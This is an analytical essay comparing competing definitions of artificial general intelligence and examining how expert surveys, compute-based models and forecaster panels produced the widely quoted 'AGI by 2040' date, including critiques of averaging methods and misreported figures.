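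*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades definitions of AGI on whether they could be used to settle a dispute. It credits this one with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so a company can't pass by choosing the tests its model is good at. The paper also points out that the definition doesn't state whether a machine qualifies if it does each task only when asked. The charter's "highly autonomous" systems would have to do more than carry out tasks on request.

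The weights are harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no long-term memory can make up the points on other abilities, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise proposes replacing the plain average with a measure of the abilities' coherence. A simple alternative would be to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. A machine with 100% on nine abilities and 1% on memory would then score 63% instead of 90%. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on memory, so their totals would also be zero, which would hide a lot of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their total can mislead, comparing a 90% system without memory to a person with amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores with it.

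### Minimal and full AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. Legg now uses two thresholds. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including devising a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony.

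In a DeepMind podcast in December 2025, Legg proposed a test for minimal AGI. Researchers would first give the machine a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known. If it passed, a team would spend a few months looking for any ordinary cognitive task that it failed, and the machine would count as AGI if they found none. The search makes it hard for a company to train its model for the test, but it also makes the result depend on how hard the team looks and which tasks it considers ordinary.

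Legg also co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the first stage might work. It lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). It calls for secret test questions, independent auditors, and a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. A system above the sample's median in all ten faculties would be close to Legg's minimal AGI, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would be some way towards full AGI.

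Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with invented systems because good tests don't yet exist for several of the faculties, including learning. Judging by other tests, today's models probably aren't minimal AGI. To test this, Legg's team would only need to ask a model to learn a simple office job over a month, which most people can do.

### Two Metaculus questions

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions with long lists of requirements. For the first, about "weakly general" AI, a single system must:

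- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by text, at the standard of the silver medal in the old Loebner Prize contest;
- get at least 90% on a set of sentences where it has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

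The second question, about "general" AI, is the one whose median date newspapers usually quote. It requires:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges deliberately try to expose the machine;
- the ability to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given a suitable robot body;
- an average of 90% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each;
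- correct first attempts at 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

In both cases the system must be unified enough to explain its own work, for example by talking through an SAT answer. Metaculus's administrators decide whether the evidence is good enough.

These lists show how quickly a test can become outdated. The exams looked demanding when people wrote the questions, but the models of 2026 are far beyond SAT mathematics. The remaining obstacles are odd because they depend on somebody organising a Turing test to the right standard and somebody wanting a robot to build a toy car. A machine could also fail the Turing test by being too knowledgeable or too quick, unless it hid these abilities. The second question might stay open for years after an AI could run a hospital, because nobody had tried to get a robot to build the toy Ferrari.

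### Ten tasks from a bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up their ten tasks in December 2024 for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Two are understanding new films and new novels, including the characters' motives and the plot twists. Five others are writing short biographies without inventing facts, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert customer, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human help. AGI Society reports that the pair regard success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

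Marcus counted at most two successes in the summer of 2026. His count is probably out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has helped to put the Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form and models have become very good at unfamiliar games. But the rule makes the final step hard, because only seven of the tasks don't call for a major prize, and a machine that did all seven would still need to do one that does.

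OpenAI said that a stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof and that Astra then formalised it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with both achievements, because that would test OpenAI's whole collection of models rather than one general system.

### One machine under every definition

Lemma is an invented model that proves hard theorems and writes most of its company's code. It does other desk work about as well as an average professional if the task fits into one session. It has no memory of earlier sessions, and it can't cook.

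| Definition | Is Lemma AGI? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | It doesn't outperform people at most work |
| $100 billion in profit | Possibly | Only its earning power counts |
| Levels of AGI | Arguably, as Competent AGI | Whether it must keep the skills it learns |
| Ten-ability score | No | Without memory it can't exceed 90% |
| Minimal AGI | No | People typically remember yesterday |
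| Full AGI | No | It also falls short of the best people at most things |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Probably | Nothing on the list calls for memory between sessions |
| Metaculus, general | Depends on why it can't cook | The rules supply a robot body, but not the skill to use it |
| Marcus and Brundage | Depends on what counts as science | A great theorem could be the eighth success |

The second Metaculus question allows the machine to be equipped with arms, so if Lemma can't cook only because it has none, it might still build the Ferrari. If it would handle objects badly even with good arms, it fails. Cooking matters most under the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

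The verdict under Marcus and Brundage's rule is based on the assumption that Lemma can do all seven of the less prestigious tasks. Its theorems might then count as an eighth, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. It seems strange for Lemma's status as AGI to depend on whether the judges regard mathematics as a science, but any rule with a fixed pass mark will have borderline cases like this.

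Now suppose that Lemma's company adds a notebook. Lemma writes down what it has learned at the end of each session and reads the notes at the start of the next. Burnell and colleagues would test the model and the notebook together, because they think evaluators should examine the whole system, including its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such additions. They call long inputs and search tools "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness, and doubt that these can replace memory that builds up over weeks.

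The best way to settle this is to test what Lemma can do with the notebook. Where the memories are stored hardly matters if Lemma can take over from a colleague after a month as well as a person could. But if it has to reread 900 pages every morning and still misses the important page, it lacks the ability that the memory test is meant to detect.

### Average people, professionals and the best person alive

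Much of the disagreement between definitions comes from which people they compare machines with. Burnell and colleagues use adults in general, while Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill. Most adults can't read an X-ray, so the median adult is much easier to beat at it than the median radiologist. Legg's full AGI must also match the best radiologist. The definitions in expert surveys, such as HLMI, the FAOL question and the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th-percentile standard, use still other comparison groups.

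Requiring breadth sets a higher bar than it seems to. Half of adults are above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties in Burnell and colleagues' list were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in eleven. So a machine only slightly above the median in every faculty would be more of an all-rounder than most people. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly concede that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough.

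Accounts of these tests are often unclear about how well an AI must perform. Live Science says an AI must do Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks at least as well as the best human experts. That standard fits the tasks tied to prizes, but most people can follow a plot twist in a film. The list mixes several standards, so a score of six or seven out of ten is hard to interpret.

### Who moved the goalposts?

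People who believe that AGI is here often accuse doubters of changing the test whenever a machine passes, and they have some good examples. Scientific American noted in 2025 that GPT-4.5 had decisively passed the Turing test that year and hardly anyone had reported it, although the test had been the main benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950. Someone from 1995 would probably have readily called such a machine intelligent.

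Doubters reply that when a machine passes a test, this can show that the test was a bad one. Anil Seth told Live Science that the Turing test measures "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues that a person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't cover, whereas a machine with the same score may not be able to. Nobody could be sure that the exam was a poor proxy for a machine's wider abilities until a machine passed it.

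Both sides can be right about different tests. A doubter who rejects a result should be able to name an ability that the test was supposed to indicate and show that the machine lacks it, which was easy to do after Deep Blue's victory. If the doubter can only say that the machine doesn't seem intelligent, they have moved the goalposts.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, criticizes Marcus for helping to write the ten-ability definition and then switching to ten tasks that look more like superintelligence. The dates don't support this, because the bet on those tasks came ten months before the definition. Forrester has a better case that the tasks are too hard. An educated adult who will never win an Oscar is still generally intelligent, and since Marcus signed a definition that uses such an adult as its standard, he should explain why he prefers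 a harder one.

The usual definition of AGI has also become much easier for machines to meet, though the newer version may be sensible. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Mitchell told Scientific American that the usual definitions dropped physical tasks once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

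### The argument that AGI already exists

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as independent. In his view, the first large language models were already general, though not very bright, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Developers trained the models only to predict the next word, yet the models could do many things that nobody had trained them for. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability, because predicting text well requires knowledge of the world.

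A person with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas accepts that language and reasoning can be separate in people, but thinks they are not cleanly separated in language models.

Others who have worked on AGI for decades disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact, would learn from far less text and would reason better. He is objecting to how the models work, which most testable definitions deliberately ignore. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Under a definition that requires only human-level ability, his assessment counts more for Astra than against it.

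Memory is a stronger objection. The book that introduced the term AGI, which Goertzel co-edited, described systems that "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created, and that have some self-understanding and self-control. This description didn't require performance at any particular human percentile, so a mediocre machine could qualify. A language model meets the description during a session, but it is much less clear that it does so over a working life.

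Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that the models of 2023 were general in a way that no earlier AI was. Morris and colleagues said much the same that year when they called such models Emerging AGI, so the two groups disagree mostly about the label. But someone who accepts the 2023 date can't also assume that AGI brings the mass automation people expect from it, because three years later that automation hasn't happened.

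### Should researchers drop the term?

Some critics think no definition will help. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan", told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems require different abilities, and these can work against each other. Young children, for example, are flexible and learn quickly but plan poorly for the long term.

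Her argument counts against treating intelligence as a single quantity, but less against definitions that list abilities, since a machine can have ten separate abilities even if nothing unites them. A machine can also avoid some human trade-offs by switching between a flexible mode and a careful one, or by passing the work to another model.

*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement about where research is going and presents choices about what society should want as if they were technical. It recommends that researchers pursue more specific goals and let more people have a say in them. The Microsoft contract supports the point about illusory agreement, because the two companies had to abandon the charter's wording as soon as money depended on it.

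Specific goals are also better for forecasting because a government could prepare for an AI that meets one without settling whether it is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic, one that can attack power grids, and one that can do all AI research without people. A machine that could design a pandemic but couldn't remember doing so would score at most 90% for general intelligence.

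## Where the date of 2040 comes from

Four forecasts from between 2009 and 2023 give even odds of something like AGI by 2040 or 2041, but they agree much less than the dates suggest. One was for a machine that passes a Turing test, another for a machine that can do most jobs, and a third for the automation of AI research. The fourth was for a machine that passes a harder Turing test, and its date of 2041 is the average of eight people's answers, none of which fell between 2040 and 2049.

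### Two surveys of much the same people

The oldest forecast comes from AGI-09, a conference for people working towards general intelligence, held in Washington in March 2009. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, asked 21 participants when AI would reach four milestones. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, list the median dates for three of them: 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for doing Nobel-quality research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* also gives median dates for a 10% chance (2020) and a 90% chance (2075) of passing the Turing test.

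The year 2040 became the date for human-level AI when AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) listed the survey in a table with others and used the Turing test as its definition. If it had used the Nobel milestone instead, the entry would have been 2045.

The participants may not have had the same Turing test in mind. The organisers told those who asked to imagine an hour's conversation rather than five minutes, because a chatbot might pass a short test by trickery. One participant expected Nobel-quality science to be easier than passing the test, since a machine has to hide its mental superiority to pass. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, fifteen years before the median date, but whether that would have satisfied the people at AGI-09 depends on how long and how hard a test they were imagining.

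*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the published study, reports strong disagreement about timing among the 21 respondents. Six were PhD students and one was a patent attorney, though all but four said they were actively doing AI research. People who attend a conference on building AGI are also likely to be more optimistic about it than other AI researchers.

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, asked about jobs. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used the same name for a much harder target, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom also told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the answers are conditional forecasts. They approached four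 groups, whose median dates were as follows:

| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
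| **All** | **549** | **170 (31%)** | **2022** | **2040** | **2075** |

The overall median of 2040 depends on the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies and was at least eight years more optimistic than any other group. Without that group, the median would have been between 2048 and 2050. The AGI group also came largely from the same series of conferences as AGI-09, so the overall median only weakly confirms the 2040 date from AGI-09. AI Impacts' table obscures part of this by mistakenly giving the most-cited authors a median of 2040, the figure for all the groups together, instead of 2050.

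*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading AI experts, and that AGI researchers may be predisposed to expect early success. It tested this by surveying other people with the same definition. AI Impacts lists the medians as 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for robotics experts and 2039 for non-experts, so only the non-experts' median was close to 2040.

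Müller and Bostrom knew that refusals might bias their results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told them that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". They pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether refusals had biased the results. They wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

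Their results don't support the idea that a singularity would arrive together with AGI. The median participant gave only a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of reaching the first threshold, and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited authors gave lower chances, 5% and 50%.

Bostrom brought the survey to a wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) still cites the book for a date of 2040 to 2050.

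### A date from the price of computing

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, built a model that dates AGI by estimating when somebody will be able to afford to train it. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains how it works. Cotra first needed the number of calculations that training would take. Nobody knew this number, so she made several guesses based on biology and gave more weight to the more plausible ones. One guess started from the processing power of a human brain, and another from all the calculations done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history.

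She then estimated how fast the available computing would grow as companies spent more, each dollar bought more calculations, and better algorithms got more out of each calculation. Multiplying these three growth factors gives the growth of "effective compute". AGI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches the amount AGI requires, which in the original model happened around the early 2050s.

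The date of 2040 came two years later, as Cotra's personal estimate rather than simply an output of the model. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. The most important reason she gave for the earlier date was that she now required less of the AI. In 2020 she had imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to do most of the work of AI research and engineering, and so make AI progress many times faster, which is closer to the start of an intelligence explosion than to AGI.

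The probabilities also fall sharply after 2040. Cotra put nearly 4 percentage points on each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1 point on each year of the following decade. She explained that spending on AI couldn't keep growing so fast for long, so if the boom didn't produce transformative AI, progress would slow. One reader objected that such a steep drop makes sense only if the slowdown is fairly certain to start right around 2040, and that accounting for uncertainty about its timing would make the drop more gradual.

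According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2020 model's main error was to underestimate the growth of effective compute. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute used for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in under 12.

Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra assumed that they would become 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she thought progress towards general ability would be slower than progress on a narrow, well-defined task, but this moved her estimate further from the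 real figure. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to the model that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox reran Davidson's version in 2025 with newer figures from Epoch AI, it gave 2030. This is encouraging for the method, since correcting a few growth rates brought it into line with many current forecasts. It also shows that one badly estimated input can move such a model's date by more than a decade.

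Cotra no longer holds the 2040 view. She later moved her even-odds date to 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone than the 2020 model's. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts of AI's programming ability that year already felt much too conservative. She gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without needing people by the end of 2026, and thought this much more likely in the next three to five years. That would be a bigger achievement than the one she had expected around 2040. Dilmegani's page for the research firm AIMultiple still listed her at 2040 in November 2026.

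### An average of eight forecasters

The January 2026 date for the Samotsvety team's forecast comes from the same page and is wrong. Samotsvety (2023) made the forecast in January 2023, with the same eight forecasters and the same results. The mistake makes an old forecast look current and turns a 10% chance spread over nearly four years into a 10% chance for a single year.

Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. The humans competing against it would be in the top 5% of the population for general knowledge and could consult experts. The team recognised that a machine might fail this test long after becoming extremely capable, and told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

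The 2041 date is the mean of the years the forecasters chose for even odds. Six of them chose years from 2034 to 2039, and the other two chose 2050 and 2060. The median, which the surveys use, would be 2038.

The mean for the 90% date, 2164, is even less informative, because it leaves out two forecasters who gave no year. They put the chance of AGI ever arriving at between 80% and 90%, since a catastrophe might prevent it. The other six answers range from 2075 to 2250. Samotsvety's good record is also limited evidence here, because it comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within a year.

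### How "around 2040" spread

The surveys on Dilmegani's page of May 2025 didn't support its claim that researchers expected AGI around 2040. AI Impacts gives medians between 2059 and 2074 for the four larger surveys from 2017 to 2022. The newest survey to give a date, AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, had a median of 2047, but Dilmegani reported its result as 2040.

By November 2026, Dilmegani had corrected the figure. The range he gave for most surveys changed from 2040–2061 to 2047–2061, with the lower end moving by the size of the correction. But the page's headline answer moved earlier, to around 2030. The firm has been revising the page since 2017, so people who cite AIMultiple for 2040 and for 2030 may both be quoting it accurately.

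The page equates AGI with the singularity, so it describes its chart as showing the anticipated year of the singularity. Müller and Bostrom deliberately left the words "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of their questionnaire because they didn't want people to associate it with particular groups or opinions. Their respondents' dates for machines that can do most jobs still became part of the evidence for a singularity.

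One of the individual predictions of 2040, from Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, was partly a joke. A reader pointed out in 2021 that Winston had said he would answer "20 years" only if "forced into a corner, with a knife at my throat". Winston had added that people had been giving this answer for fifty years and that it would be true eventually. Dilmegani reworded the entry and replied that he should have read the source more carefully. Five years later, the list still gave Winston's prediction as 2040, with a note that the date was hard to estimate.

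News stories made the claim stronger. Live Science put the singularity before 2040, though the same article gave AIMultiple's range for a 50% chance of human-level AI as 2040 to 2061. The article also said the new analysis had cut twenty years from earlier predictions. With the correct median for the 2023 survey, the date moved from about 2060 to 2047, a drop of about thirteen years.

Mediastreet, apparently reposting a *Popular Mechanics* article, repeated Dilmegani's sentence about 2040 word for word. By January 2026, the magazine's headline was *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2026). No survey on AIMultiple's page has a median near that date. The page listed predictions of 2026 from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, but two company heads are a poor basis for attributing the claim to "scientists".

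### What an average of these dates would mean

Dilmegani reached AIMultiple's 2025 total of 8,590 predictions by adding 5,288 survey participants, 3,290 participants in Metaculus questions and 12 well-known individuals. The Metaculus figure adds up the participants in four questions, so someone who answered all four is counted four times. One of those questions asked when top forecasters would expect AGI, so its participants were predicting other people's forecasts.

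The page states that 550 people answered Müller and Bostrom's question, but that is roughly how many they invited, and only 170 replied. Another survey on the page had 475 respondents, but none of them had to give a date for AGI. AI Impacts lists 1,714 participants, not all 2,778, for the 2023 survey question that produced the 2047 median.

Correct counts still wouldn't make the dates comparable:

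| Source | Year of forecast | Number of people | Event | Date for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | 21 | Passing a Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | Doing most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Cotra | 2022 | 1 | Doing most AI research and engineering | About 2040 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | 8 | Passing a much harder Turing test | 2041 |
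| AI Impacts | 2023 | 1,714 | Doing every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

Averaging predicted dates for different events can produce a date that doesn't match any of them, even when the same people make all the predictions. At the AGI-09 conference, 21 people estimated when AI would pass a third-grade exam, pass a Turing test and do Nobel-quality research. Their median dates were 2030, 2040 and 2045, which average to 2038.

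Weighting surveys by size makes the average depend mostly on the biggest survey. If AGI-09, Müller and Bostrom's survey, and AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023 are weighted by number of respondents, the average of their medians is 2049. Entering the 2023 survey's median as 2040, as Dilmegani did, lowers the average to 2044. A larger sample reduces random error in a survey's estimate of its own population's views, but it doesn't correct a copying mistake or make forecasts about jobs comparable to forecasts about Turing tests.

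The year of each forecast also matters. For someone at AGI-09, 2040 was 31 years away, but for Cotra in 2022 it was only 18. An average counts both forecasts equally, although the earlier forecasters had seen none of the progress in between. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when people make them. Old forecasts are useful for checking whether this is true, but a current estimate shouldn't treat them as new evidence. AI Impacts' own approach is better because it lists each survey in a separate row and gives the exact wording of each definition.

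### A plan with 2040 in its title

The 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* may add to the confusion. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote it as a proposal for delaying superintelligence. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and they ban rapid intelligence explosions. AI research becomes much more open, and in the mid-2030s development pauses at systems that match the best human experts but work faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after about a decade of work to make it safe.

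AGI in most senses would therefore exist years before 2040, even if the plan succeeded. The team gives something like the plan only a 5–20% chance. Its forecasts are separate from the plan. In an update published after the scenario, the AI Futures Project reported that its expected dates had moved slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and without a slowdown he expects superintelligence within a few years.

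## What expert surveys ask and what their median dates mean

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2047, which AIMultiple once listed as 2040. The same survey gave a median of 2116 for machines that can do every job, although the two milestones sound much the same. The 69-year gap probably has more to do with how AI Impacts asked the questions than with any technical obstacle. Smaller choices about wording and how to average the answers can also move the dates by decades.

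### Who answers

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Instead of picking experts by reputation, it writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added three more and a journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates for even odds:

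| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people in 2023, and 15% took part, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. The other 85% might think differently, so AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and many respondents received $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey.

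AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who took part expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, but AI Impacts points out that their response rate was only 4%. Their survey was about attitudes to AI, so it neither supports nor contradicts the date of 2047.

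The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. That shift was too large to be sampling noise. But the surveys also covered specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and the dates for these came forward by only one year on average. For eleven of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the date moved later. Distant dates tend to move more than near ones, and researchers expected most of the tasks within ten years, but the HLMI date moved further even in proportion to how far away it was.

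The 2024 round took place in December of that year, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in the same month as the survey results, so that forecast was already out of date when it was published.

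Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in late 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 researchers they contacted took part. Its dates don't fit into the series above because its questions were different. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defines high-level machine intelligence as machines being able to do "every or almost every task" people can do now. Machines could meet that definition without doing the hardest tasks, so the date could be decades earlier than if every task were required. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team reworded many of the other questions too. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, which AI Impacts would do well to copy. Asking the same people twice shows whether individuals have changed their minds, whereas with a new sample, the answers may differ only because the people do.

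### Two ways to ask about the same year

AI Impacts randomly splits its respondents in half. It asks one half in how many years they think HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities version). It asks the other half how likely HLMI is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years version).

A researcher with a settled forecast would give the same one in either question format, but the raw answers from 2023 differ widely. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets them out in full. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, or by 2043. In the fixed-years half, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063. Researchers got one format or the other at random, so the difference is a framing effect.

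Grace and colleagues report the same pattern after processing the answers. The fixed-probabilities half gave even odds in 17 years, which is 2040 counting from 2023, and the fixed-years half gave even odds in 34 years, which is 2057. Citing this survey for "AGI around 2040" would therefore mean using only the first half of the respondents, since the published date of 2047 combines both.

Nobody has established why the two versions differ. One possible reason is that asking for the year when something becomes 90% likely suggests that it eventually will, while asking for a probability lets a sceptic write 0%. People may also pick round numbers, such as 20 years for something that seems far off but not absurdly so.

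In a third approach, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, instead of asking for a date. If an area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, it has twenty years to go at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, or 2042. The calculation assumes a constant pace, which would make the date too late if progress keeps accelerating. Sixty percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first. The method also has a bias toward early dates, because HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level, while the median describes a middling one.

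### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. To combine thousands of these, including answers to both versions of the question, AI Impacts first turns each set of three into a continuous curve. It uses the gamma distribution, under which the probability that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k)θ^k)) ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

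Here k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time. The fraction at the front, where Γ is the gamma function, makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer picks the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points but usually misses the third. Adamczewski found that the third point sometimes has almost no effect on the fitted curve. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it not happening by then from one in ten to one in 5,000. Fitting by squared gaps counts a miss of a few percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%, though near certainty it represents a much larger change of opinion. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points,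 which is fairer to the respondents but hardly changed the overall result.

How to combine the curves matters much more. AI Impacts averages all the curves' probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 2%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. For arrival by 2100, they give 15%, 90% and 99%, so the mean is 68% and the median is 90%. The enthusiast raises the mean early, and the sceptic later keeps it well below 100%. Adamczewski found this pattern in every question he checked.

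The AI Impacts survey's 2047 date is the year when an averaged curve reaches 50%, not the date that the median researcher gave. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 50% date was the median of the dates participants gave. An average of 50% can come from respondents who are each undecided or from a group split between yes and no. Adamczewski found such a split on full automation of labor. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and relatively few people gave a probability close to the average.

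Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. When respondents could name any number of years, their mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, because a few entered enormous numbers.

Adamczewski's own analysis uses the median probability in each year and also pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving each question equal weight. He compares it with a rerun of the original method, which gives 2110 for occupations where the published paper has 2116:

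| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from including the occupation answers, because his method gives about the same 50% dates as the original when he applies it to each question separately. Switching from mean to median mostly affects the ends of the curve. The 2843 date, for example, depends on a minority who think full automation may never happen, and the median gives their extreme answers no extra weight.

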